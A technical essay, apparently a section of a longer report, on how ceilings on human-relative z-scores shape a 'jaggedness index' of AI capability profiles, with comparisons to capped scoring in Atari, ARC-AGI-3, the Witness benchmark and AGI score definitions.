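A round number's main advantage is that it is the same for every task. An evaluator needs only a mean and an SD to apply it, and readers can compare profiles from different sources without looking up separate limits. But readers can't tell from it what share of people could reach the ceiling. A normal anchor has the same advantage and adds a percentile label, but that label could be badly wrong.

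An empirical anchor makes the label accurate but gives each task its own limit. A spike could reach 2.51 on the 2010 AIME and 7 on a pass/fail task that 2% of people can do. The second task could then affect the spread of the profile far more than the first because of how human scores are distributed, rather than anything about the model.

An evaluator can also change the scores instead of the ceiling. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, distinguishes ordinary z-scores, which keep the shape of the original distribution, from normalised z-scores, which force it into a normal curve. To normalise a model's score, an evaluator finds the percentage of people the model beats, usually counting half of any ties, and looks up the z-score for that percentile. A ceiling of 2.33 then marks the 99th percentile on every task, apart from the effects of ties. The jaggedness index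 treats a step from 0 to 1 as equal to a step from 1 to 2, but the guidelines warn that normalised scores generally show only order, so the two steps may not represent the same difference in ability.

A fixed ceiling of 3 is the most practical choice for a profile that covers many tasks, because few tasks have enough data to set a better one. Where the human scores are available, the evaluator can print beside each bar the actual share of people who matched or beat the model. This gives readers the percentile information while keeping the same scale for every task.

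| Ceiling | C on the 2010 AIME | Human data needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round number, 3 | 3 (14.6 points) | Mean and SD | Same limit on every task | Up to 10% of people may reach it |
| Normal 99th percentile | 2.33 (12.4 points) | Mean and SD | Same limit, with a percentile label | Up to 15.6% of people may reach it |
| Normal 99.9th percentile | 3.09 (14.9 points) | Mean and SD | Clips fewer scores | Up to 9.5% of people may reach it |
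| Empirical 99th percentile | 2.51 (13 points) | Scores of at least 299 people | Accurate label for that group | Different limit on each task; fails with ties and rare skills |
| Empirical 99.9th percentile | 2.82 (14 points) | Scores of at least 2,995 people | Preserves more differences at the top | Few baselines are large enough |
| 99th percentile with normalised scores | 2.33 (13 points) | Scores of at least 299 people | Same limit and an accurate label | Equal steps may not mean equal differences in ability |
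| Guaranteed top 1% for any shape | 9.95 (unreachable) | Mean and SD | Needs no assumption about shape | Clips almost nothing |

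## The jaggedness index and what the ceiling does to trends

The jaggedness index, J, reduces a profile to one number, the standard deviation of its clipped z-scores. If a profile has N tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped z-score on task i, and m is the mean of those scores, then

J = √( ((z′₁ − m)² + (z′₂ − m)² + … + (z′ₙ − m)²) / N )

Morris and colleagues define the trend, ΔJ, as one generation's J minus the previous generation's. The model has become more jagged if ΔJ is positive and smoother if it is negative.

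J is 0 when every score in the profile is the same, whether good or bad. Its upper limit comes from the clipping. No clipped score is further than C from zero, so the average of the squared scores is at most C². The variance is that average minus m², so

J ≤ √(C² − m²)

J can therefore never exceed C, and it reaches C only when half the tasks are at the ceiling and half at the floor. An odd number of tasks can't split evenly, so with five tasks and C = 3, the maximum J is 2.94.

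Dividing by N matters when a profile has few tasks. Some statistical software divides by N − 1 by default, which would make J 41% larger for a profile of two tasks and could put it above C.

### From 1.50 to 0.91

Morris and colleagues calculate J for the two Gemini models in their worked example. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores of 1.99 and −1.02 give a J of 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's 2.29 and 0.47 give 0.91. The mean z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 between the two models. They interpret the 0.60 fall in J as a sign that Gemini is becoming smoother, because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

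The human means cancel out of this trend, so only the improvements and the human SDs matter:

ΔJ = ½ × (1.05/3.5 − 34/22.8) = −0.60

The 22.8 figure describes differences between puzzles, whereas the SD across people was at least 33.4 percentage points. With an SD of 33.4, J falls from 1.34 to 0.98, a drop of 0.36. J would still fall if the SD were higher, because a score between 0 and 100% can't have an SD above 50 points, and an SD of 50 would give a drop of 0.19.

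Two tasks are too few to describe Gemini as a whole, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is simplified. The highest possible z-score is 2.50 on the mathematics test and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47.

Later models are already close to that value. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three models' scores on both tests, and the table converts those scores using the human figures from the worked example.

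| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | z, mathematics | z, puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 41% | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 75% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 94% | 72.8% | 2.25 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 86.2% | 2.50 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 100% | 90.5% | 2.50 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Leading models, November 2026 | 100% (assumed) | 98.5% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
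| Perfect scores | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |

ARC Prize lists the 98.5% score for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The mathematics score in that row is an assumption, because evaluators have been retiring the test. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which combined the 2024 and 2025 contests, stopped adding new models once scores had saturated, with the top score at 98.13% in April 2026. The newer 2026 contest remained challenging for only a few months longer. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports a score of 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 that June.

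We can therefore learn almost nothing more from these two tests about whether leading models are becoming less jagged. A model with a perfect puzzle score could reach a J of 0 only by getting worse at mathematics, because its AIME z-score would have to fall to 1.57, which corresponds to 11.7 points out of 15.

### J on an intelligence test

Some older models have a broader set of human-normed scores. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted 11 parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, and gave them to six models. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. The test's index scores have a human mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so a score of 145 is a z-score of 3. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues do not calculate J, but it can be calculated from their published scores.

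| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | J, C = 3 | J, C = 2.33 | J from the 11 subtests, C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 2.01 | 1.70 | 2.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 2.67 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 2.70 | 2.20 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 2.73 | 2.20 | 2.61 |
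| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 2.77 | 2.20 | 2.61 |

These models were extremely jagged. With C set to 3, the largest possible J for three scores is 2.83, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's J was within 0.06 of that.

A higher J did not mean a worse model. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched or beat Gemini 1.5 Flash on all three indexes, but it was more jagged because its extra ability was mostly verbal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest J mainly because its perceptual reasoning, though still poor, was much better than the others'.

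Lowering C to 2.33, the 99th percentile of a normal distribution, gives four of the six models the same J, 2.20, which is the largest possible. Computing J from the 11 subtests instead of the three indexes makes GPT-4 Turbo the most jagged model and shrinks the gap between the two Gemini models from 0.42 to 0.07.

### A trend that reverses

The ceiling can also determine whether J rises or falls. In this invented example, a model improves on all five tasks from one generation to the next.

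| Task | Generation one, raw | Clipped at 3 | Generation two, raw | Clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 2.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

For generation one, the clipped scores differ from their mean by 2.1, 2.1, 0.1, −1.4 and −2.9. The squares add up to 19.2, so the variance is 19.2/5 = 3.84 and J is √3.84, or 1.96. For generation two, the differences are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, −0.8 and −2.8. Their squares add up to 12.8, so the variance is 2.56 and J is 1.60, which makes the model appear to have become smoother.

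Without clipping, the same calculation gives 4.96 for generation one and 11.28 for generation two, so the model appears to have become more than twice as jagged. Other ceilings give these results:

| Ceiling | J, generation one | J, generation two | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.68 | 1.30 | Falls |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.60 | Falls |
| 5 | 2.65 | 2.36 | Falls |
| 7.3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | About level |
| 10 | 4.24 | 4.56 | Rises |
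| None | 4.96 | 11.28 | Rises |

To see why, consider what happens when one clipped score rises slightly and the others stay the same. For each unit of increase, the variance changes by 2(z′ᵢ − m)/N. J is the square root of the variance, so it changes by

(z′ᵢ − m) / (N × J)

Progress on a task therefore increases J if the task is above the profile's mean and reduces J if it is below. Progress beyond the ceiling has no effect. In the example, J reflects the full gains of 1.5 and 1 on the two weakest tasks but none of the gains of 18 and 6 on the two strongest.

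The floor has the opposite effect. If a model's worst z-score rises from −10 to −4, J stays the same, though the model has become much less uneven. But as models improve, fewer of their scores will fall below the floor and more will rise above the ceiling, so over several generations clipping will mostly lower J.

The unclipped trend isn't obviously better. Task 1 alone accounts for 71% of generation two's unclipped variance, so the unclipped J comes close to measuring a single skill. Whether the model has become more jagged depends on how much the step from 12 to 30 matters. It probably makes little practical difference in chess, where a program at 12 already beats everyone, but it could be the most important change in the profile if the task is finding software flaws.

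### Why J falls to zero

The effect is clearest when a model improves by the same amount on every task, because its raw scores stay just as uneven. Suppose five raw z-scores start at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each rises by 1 per generation, and C is 3.

| Generation | Raw z-scores | Clipped z-scores | J, unclipped | J, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
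| 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.41 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.41 | 0 |

J must eventually fall toward zero for any model that keeps improving on every task, because J can't exceed √(C² − m²), where C is the ceiling and m is the mean clipped score. With C at 3, J is at most 2.24 when m is 2, at most 0.77 when m is 2.9, and zero when m is 3. A model with raw z-scores of 80, 40, 12, 5 and 3.5 has an unclipped J of 29.1 and a clipped J of 0, since all five scores are clipped to 3.

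Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge the view that it is a passing stage and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself to overcome any relative weakness. A J of zero could not settle that disagreement, because it would show only that the system was at least C standard deviations above the human baseline on every task. Its abilities above that level could still be very uneven.

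A model that gets full marks on every test often still has a J above zero, because its J is the standard deviation of the tests' highest reachable z-scores after clipping. This value depends only on the tests, the people who took them and C. It was 0.47 for the two tests in the worked example.

Removing the human norms does not solve the problem. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also built a benchmark of nine new subtests that could go far beyond human limits. Its number sequences run to 1,600 items, compared with nine in the human test. They gave it to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and reported the percentage of correct answers on each subtest. The standard deviation across the nine percentages fell from 19.4 points for the earliest model to 8.1 for the latest.

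Part of that fall reflects real progress on weak subjects. Accuracy at spotting what is missing from a picture rose from 53.1% to 79.6%, so the paper's description of this kind of visual skill as "largely stagnant" looks too pessimistic. But the scoring ceiling also contributed to the fall. All four working-memory subtests reached 100%, so the models' strongest skills could not pull further ahead. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect the benchmark to be so easy for future models that it won't detect changes in them, unless someone keeps adding harder questions.

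### Which forecasts survive clipping

Morris and colleagues propose several ways to use profiles and J to anticipate what AI will do next. One is to watch for a rise in a model's general level of ability, which they call its floor (not to be confused with the clipping floor). They argue that a higher general level makes dangerous spikes more likely, because specialised skills then have more to build on. For instance, planning a biological attack takes reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together. A general level that is rising and becoming more even across skills might therefore show that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

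The simplest measure of that level is the lowest z-score in the profile. Clipping doesn't change it as long as it is above −C, so the clipped profile can usually still be used for this purpose. J is a poor substitute because it falls both when the weakest skill improves and when the strongest one reaches the ceiling. The lowest score can also be uninformative for very uneven models. Three of the six models that took the Wechsler test scored 50 on perceptual reasoning, a z-score of −3.33. With a floor of −3, the profile would not show any improvement until they passed 55.

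Coey objects that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator, because by the time a very jagged model matches people on its worst task, it is already far beyond them on others. The same happens in the six-generation example, where the lowest score reaches the human mean in generation three, when the average raw z-score is 2 and the highest is 4. Both arguments can be right about different dangers. A plan that fails if any step fails depends on the weakest skill it needs, but a model can acquire a single dangerous skill while its lowest score is still poor.

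Weaknesses can also disappear too quickly to predict well from a trend. On the small games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% less than two months later. Changing only the software around a model can also make a large difference. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could only carry forward notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

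Another proposed use is spotting spikes early, so that governments can see which abilities are growing fastest and prepare defences. Morris and colleagues also suggest watching for spikes in coding and AI research, which might be early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

Clipped scores are largely unsuitable for tracking how a spike grows. A profile shows a skill rising from 1 to 3, but no growth beyond 3. In the two-generation example, task 1 grew fastest, yet its clipped score shows no growth. The profile gives warning only while the skill is within C standard deviations of the human mean, and for a dangerous skill the growth beyond that range may matter most. Using experts as the human baseline usually moves the ceiling to a higher level of skill, which gives a longer warning, but measuring how fast a spike is growing still requires the raw scores.

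The last group of forecasts concerns work. The paper's hypothesis is that jagged models complement workers while smooth ones replace them. Coey's toy model of production shows how this could happen. In this model, a job's output is the product of the quality of each of its tasks, so doing one task badly ruins the output of the whole job.

Suppose a job has four tasks and a person does each with a quality of 0.8. An AI has a quality of 0.99 on three tasks and 0.3 on the fourth.

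| Who does the work | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.8⁴ | 0.41 |
| AI alone | 0.99³ × 0.3 | 0.29 |
| AI on three tasks, person on the fourth | 0.99³ × 0.8 | 0.78 |

While the AI is jagged, the person and the AI together produce nearly twice what the person produces alone. If the AI improves to 0.8 on its weak task, it can produce 0.78 by itself, and the person no longer adds anything. The worker could therefore be replaced suddenly, after a long period of being very valuable.

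This depends on being able to split the job up cheaply. Coey points out that many jobs are hard to divide into separate tasks, which limits the gains from a jagged model, but that firms have a reason to reorganise those jobs to make them easier to divide.

This forecast depends mainly on whether the AI is better or worse at each task than the person it would replace. If the human baseline consists of people who do the job, the sign of the z-score shows this, and clipping never changes the sign. But J doesn't reflect the sign, so a model with a z-score of −2 on every task and a model with 2 on every task both have a J of 0, even though only the second could replace anyone. The number of tasks with a z-score above zero is more useful, though it also leaves out the cost of running the AI.

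### Tasks that count equally and tasks that don't

J weights every task equally, so it depends on how an evaluator divides a model's abilities into tasks. On the Wechsler test, perceptual reasoning makes up one of the three indexes but four of the 11 subtests. Neither share measures how often users will need perceptual reasoning.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* uses a bridge to show what equal weights can miss. The bridge has two kinds of span between its supports, one 2 metres long and one 8 metres long, and the longer ones are more dangerous. An engineer who counts each span once gets an average of 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

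0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

The supports represent things the model knows, and the spans are the gaps it has to fill by guessing. If users' questions are spread evenly, the share that falls in each gap is proportional to the gap's size. A benchmark that takes one question from each gap will therefore make the model look more reliable than users find it. When the supports are scattered at random, the gap a user's question falls in is, on average, twice the size of the average gap.

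In the model, adding more knowledge does not remove this difference. With twice as many supports, the spans are 1 and 4 metres, the ordinary average is 2.5 and the walker's average is 3.4, so the ratio between the averages is still 1.36. But the standard deviation of the spans has halved from 3 to 1.5. An index like J, which measures absolute spread, would therefore make the bridge look smoother, although people still spend 80% of their walk on the longer spans. The bridge is safer because its spans are half as long, but its relative unevenness has not changed.

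Real users ask some kinds of questions more often than others. According to *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an organisation will lose more from AI errors than a benchmark suggests if the tasks it most often uses the AI for are the ones the AI handles worst. An organisation that mostly uses the AI for what it does well should get better results than the benchmark suggests.

An evaluator could put such weights into J. If wᵢ is the share of use that goes to task i, and the shares add up to 1, the weighted mean and index are

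m = Σ wᵢz′ᵢ and J = √( Σ wᵢ(z′ᵢ − m)² )

Suppose 60% of a company's use of the model is for task 5 of the two-generation example, the model's weakest task, and 10% is for each of the others.

| | Generation one | Generation two |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Mean, company's weights | −0.55 | 0.4 |
| J, equal weights | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| J, company's weights | 2.01 | 1.80 |

The weights barely change J for generation one, but they move the model's mean score from well above the human mean to below it. J can mislead when the weights are even more concentrated on one task. If the company used the model for task 5 96% of the time and for each other task 1% of the time, generation one's J would fall to 0.77, because nearly all of the company's experience would be equally bad. The weighted mean, −1.86, describes that experience much better. Gans recommends that providers publish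 performance by type of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

### What to report beside J

The most important addition is the full profile, with the raw z-score printed beside each clipped bar. Readers can use it to calculate a weighted mean or look up the skill they care about. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* recommends publishing a measure of the worst results alongside averages when rare failures have serious consequences, and the simplest such measure is the lowest z-score.

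An evaluator should also state how many tasks are at the ceiling or floor, and how many have reached the test's maximum score. In the two-generation example, the number at the ceiling rises from two to three, so readers would know that some of the apparent smoothing may come from clipping. Reporting the J of a model with perfect scores would also help. Readers could compare that value, 0.47, with Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91 and see that the index had limited room to fall through further progress.

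Calculating J at several ceilings, such as 2.33, 3, 5 and 10, and once without clipping, takes almost no extra work. If J moves in the same direction every time, the choice of ceiling isn't causing the trend. The two Gemini models pass this check because all four of their z-scores lie between −2.33 and 2.33, where none of these ceilings changes them. For the invented model, the direction depends on the ceiling, so its evaluator should report that the model's weaker skills are catching up while its strongest skill pulls further away.

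Measuring a trend in J also requires the same tasks and the same human baseline for every generation of models. Leading models can saturate a test within a year or two, so an evaluator will often have to replace it with a harder one, and J may jump for that reason alone. The evaluator can avoid this by running the older models on the new test too, as long as those models are still available.

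## How other AI benchmarks have capped human-relative scores

Nobody has yet tracked a jaggedness profile across several generations of real models. Other benchmarks have capped human-relative scores for longer, and AI systems have already reached some of those caps.

### Atari games

For years researchers tested learning agents on a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. Bowling stops at 300 points and Asteroids can run into the millions, so they compared games using the human-normalised score:

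(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. Random play gets 0% and the human reference player gets 100%.

The next table applies the formula to raw scores from *Agent57* (2020), the paper that introduced DeepMind's agent of that name. MuZero is an earlier DeepMind agent.

| Game | Random | Human | MuZero | Agent57 | MuZero, normalised | Agent57, normalised |
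|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 4,549,994 | 300,510 | 27,469% | 1,812% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 47,389 | 6,785,559 | 150,855 | 14,538% | 322% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 1,279 | 23,072 | 171% | 3,120% |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 260 | 251 | 172% | 166% |

MuZero's mean over these four games is 10,588%, and Beam Rider alone accounts for 65% of it. If MuZero had done no better than random play at Bowling, its mean would have fallen by only 43 percentage points.

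Many papers reported the median instead of the mean, because a few enormous scores barely move it. But the median of 57 games is the 29th-highest score, so an agent could fail completely at 28 games without lowering it.

*Agent57* caps each game's score at 100% before averaging. Extra points above the human score in Beam Rider therefore don't raise the average, and an agent can reach 100% only by at least matching the human player in every game. The paper's agent, Agent57, was the first to do so. The capped average can't distinguish it from any later agent that also beats the human player in every game, because both score 100%.

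A capped score could still measure how quickly an agent reached human level, which *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) set out to improve. In the game Alien, its agent, MEME, reached 592% of human level after 200 million frames of play, while the older Agent57 had reached only 42% after a billion.

"Human level" was also far below the best human play. *Agent57* labels its human scores "average human", but *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives the same numbers, rounded, for a "gamer", and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the player as a professional. On a scale where the gamer's score is 100%, human world records average 123,001%.

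The 2020 paper that introduced the DreamerV2 agent recommends measuring an agent's score in each game against the world record, an idea it credits to Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), and capping each result at 100%. The cap is meant to make every game count to a similar degree and keep a few outliers from dominating the mean.

In Berzerk, the human-relative score depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. Dreamer, the 2023 paper's agent, scored 10,557, compared with 2,630 for the gamer and 1,057,940 for the record. That is 416% of the gamer's level, which a human-level cap would reduce to 100%, but only 1% of the record.

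The paper gives averages for several agents after 200 million steps of play. PPO is an older, widely used learning method.

| Average over all games | Gamer | PPO | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to the gamer | 100% | 892% | 3,054% | 3,381% |
| Relative to the record | 13% | 21% | 66% | 74% |
| Relative to the record, capped | 13% | 21% | 34% | 38% |

Nearly half of Dreamer's 74% came from scores beyond the human records. The cap removed that part and left PPO unchanged, so Dreamer's score fell from 3.5 times PPO's to 1.8 times. The agents' ranking stayed the same, and Dreamer, at 38%, still had plenty of room to improve.

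*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposed two other summaries. The interquartile mean pools every run on every game, trims the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, so extreme results at either end have little effect. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target γ, with results above the target counting as no shortfall. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), which uses both, notes that the gap assumes improvements beyond γ are unimportant. If γ is 100%, the gap is 100% minus the capped mean.

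Suppose an agent's eight results are 20%, 50%, 90%, 110%, 150%, 300%, 2,000% and 27,500%. The table shows how each summary responds to a change at either end.

| Summary | Original results | Best result doubles | Worst result falls to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,778% | 7,215% | 3,775% |
| Median | 130% | 130% | 130% |
| Interquartile mean | 162.5% | 162.5% | 162.5% |
| Mean capped at 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80% |
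| Optimality gap | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20% |

Only the capped mean and the optimality gap respond noticeably to the agent's worst game, which is an advantage over trimming when the safety question is about weaknesses.

All of these scores divide by the gap between random play and one human result, whereas a z-score divides by the variation between people. An agent at 416% could therefore be better than nearly everyone or, as in Berzerk, score about a hundredth of what the best person scored. Converting the agent's result to a z-score would require scores from many players.

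### The cap in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, measures efficiency. For each level that an AI completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, here a single number of actions. Reasoning and calls to tools don't count as actions. Squaring punishes waste, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%.

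Published descriptions differ on whether the ratio is capped before or after squaring. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the formula as min(1.15, h/a)², which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text puts the maximum at 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) report that the official scoring code also squares first, so the formula in the technical report is probably an error.

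The report justifies the cap with the example of an AI that discovers a 2-action exploit on a level where the baseline is 20 actions. The table shows the calculation for that level.

| AI's actions | (20/a)² | Official level score | Score from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 18 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 19 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
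| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An AI reaches the official cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, since 1/√1.15 is 0.93. Someone who reads "1.15 times the human baseline" as a limit on efficiency would expect it to need 13% fewer actions. ARC Prize also stops an AI after five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

A game's score is an average of its level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Suppose the AI finds the 2-action exploit on level 3 of a five-level game and takes twice the baseline number of actions on every other level. Without a level cap its average would be

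(12 × 0.25 + 3 × 100) / 15 = 20.2

or 2,020%. A separate limit stops a game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed, which here would reduce 2,020% to 100%. A mostly inefficient player would still get full marks. With the level cap, the exploit counts as 1.15 instead of 100 and the game's score is 43%.

### The human baseline and the April 2026 changes

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. If the number of these players is even, it uses the higher of the two middle values. The calculation excludes people who failed the level, so the same score can mean different things on levels with different human completion rates.

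ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of people who finished each public game. All ten players finished the game r11l, so six of the ten matched or beat the baseline on its last level. Only two of 12 finished sp80. The baseline for its last level is the slower of those two, so an AI that matches it does better than the ten people who did not finish. This is the reverse of the problem with a percentile-anchored ceiling, because the baseline has the same name on every level but represents a different share of people.

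ARC Prize has changed the scoring rules since the software's first release. In March 2026 it introduced the squaring and the level weights. On 14 April it moved the baseline from the second-best human to the median and raised the level cap from 1 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The changelog lists no later change to the scoring.

ARC Prize had found a level where an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count unreachable, which was unfair when the baseline came from an exceptional run. The old cap also meant that someone who comfortably beat the baseline on all levels but one could not score 100%. ARC Prize said the net effect was half a percentage point for both people and AI. But *Workspace Optimization* found that baselines rose by an average of 15.8% per game in the fifteen games ARC Prize republished that day. An AI below the cap would then score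 about a third more for the same play.

The higher cap lets good levels make up for bad ones. If an AI scores 1.15 on the first four levels of a five-level game, it needs only 0.7 on the last to get 100%, because

(10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.7) / 15 = 1

A level score of 0.7 corresponds to about 20% more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means human efficiency or better on every level is therefore no longer strictly true. An AI that scores 100% must still have completed every level, because the limit on game scores prevents efficiency on other levels from making up for an unsolved one.

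### What the cap did to ARC-AGI-3 scores

When the technical report came out, the best official score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Part of this rise comes from software that preserves a model's reasoning between requests. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra used such software when it scored its widely quoted 99.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% without it. Without the software, Astra scored 62.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also relied on a similar adapter.

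The cap hides how far the best models now exceed the baseline. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. A level played at that average would score 4.3 without the cap but scores 1.15 with it. A successor that used half as many actions would still score 1.15.

Weaker systems also reach the cap. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that completed 143 of the 183 public levels. Of the levels it completed, it matched or beat the baseline on 66% and reached the cap on 62%, so only about 4% were at or above the baseline but below the cap. Its overall score was only 59.4% because of the levels it failed or played inefficiently.

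momom2, a forum commenter, objects that this scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance and comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. The first half is right. The second half overstates it, since the baseline is now the median successful player and scores below it vary continuously. In practice, though, the results have been more clear-cut than ARC Prize expected. It had predicted that AI would need far more exploration than people even on games it could solve. Instead, leading models that worked out a game's rules generally went on to play about as efficiently as people do.

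The best evidence of what such a cap does comes from *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark that adopted it. *Witness* tested 18 models on path-drawing puzzles with hidden rules and reported scores for the first five levels of each game with and without the caps. A score of 100 means the model used as many actions as the average for team members who solved the levels without seeing the rules.

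| Model | Levels solved, of 1,700 | Score with caps | Score without caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable-5 | 414 | 36.4 | 156.3 |
| Opus-5 | 405 | 30.6 | 210.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra-Pro | 399 | 29.8 | 224.1 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 389 | 27.6 | 182.7 |

Removing the caps drops Fable-5 from first place to fourth and puts GPT-6-Astra-Pro first. The uncapped scores make all four models look superhuman, although each failed about three-quarters of the full set of levels. A few very short solutions can raise a score this much, because a level solved in a tenth of the reference count adds as much as 100 equally weighted levels solved in exactly the reference count. The capped ranking is the better guide to reliable performance on these levels, but the caps also discard a real difference in how efficiently the models solve the puzzles they understand.

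### Ten points for each ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and each area contributes at most 10% to a total "AGI Score".

GPT-5 scored 57%:

| Area | GPT-5's score, out of 10 |
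|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| Reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later system that earned a perfect olympiad score would get the same 10. Further progress can raise the total only in areas where the model falls short, so the cap directs attention to weaknesses, much as the Atari cap did.

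Under this scoring, an AI with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would still get 90%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights on these grounds, questioning whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by setting the threshold for AGI at 100%, which no system can reach with a zero in any area. The objection is stronger against treating a score of 90% as nearly AGI.

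*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the area scores are averaged, using a range of exponents, with lower ones penalising uneven profiles more. With an exponent of 1, GPT-5 still scores 57%. With 0.5, which means averaging the square roots of the area scores and squaring the result, it scores 49%. As the exponent approaches zero, the average approaches the geometric mean, which is zero because GPT-5 scored zero in one area, memory storage.

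### Comparing the caps

| Score | Anchor for the cap | Can strength offset weakness? | What happened at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, capped at human level | One professional player | Not beyond human level in any game | Agent57 reached 100%, and later work aimed for speed |
| Atari, capped at the record | Human world record in each game | Yes, up to the record | Dreamer passed some records but averaged 38% |
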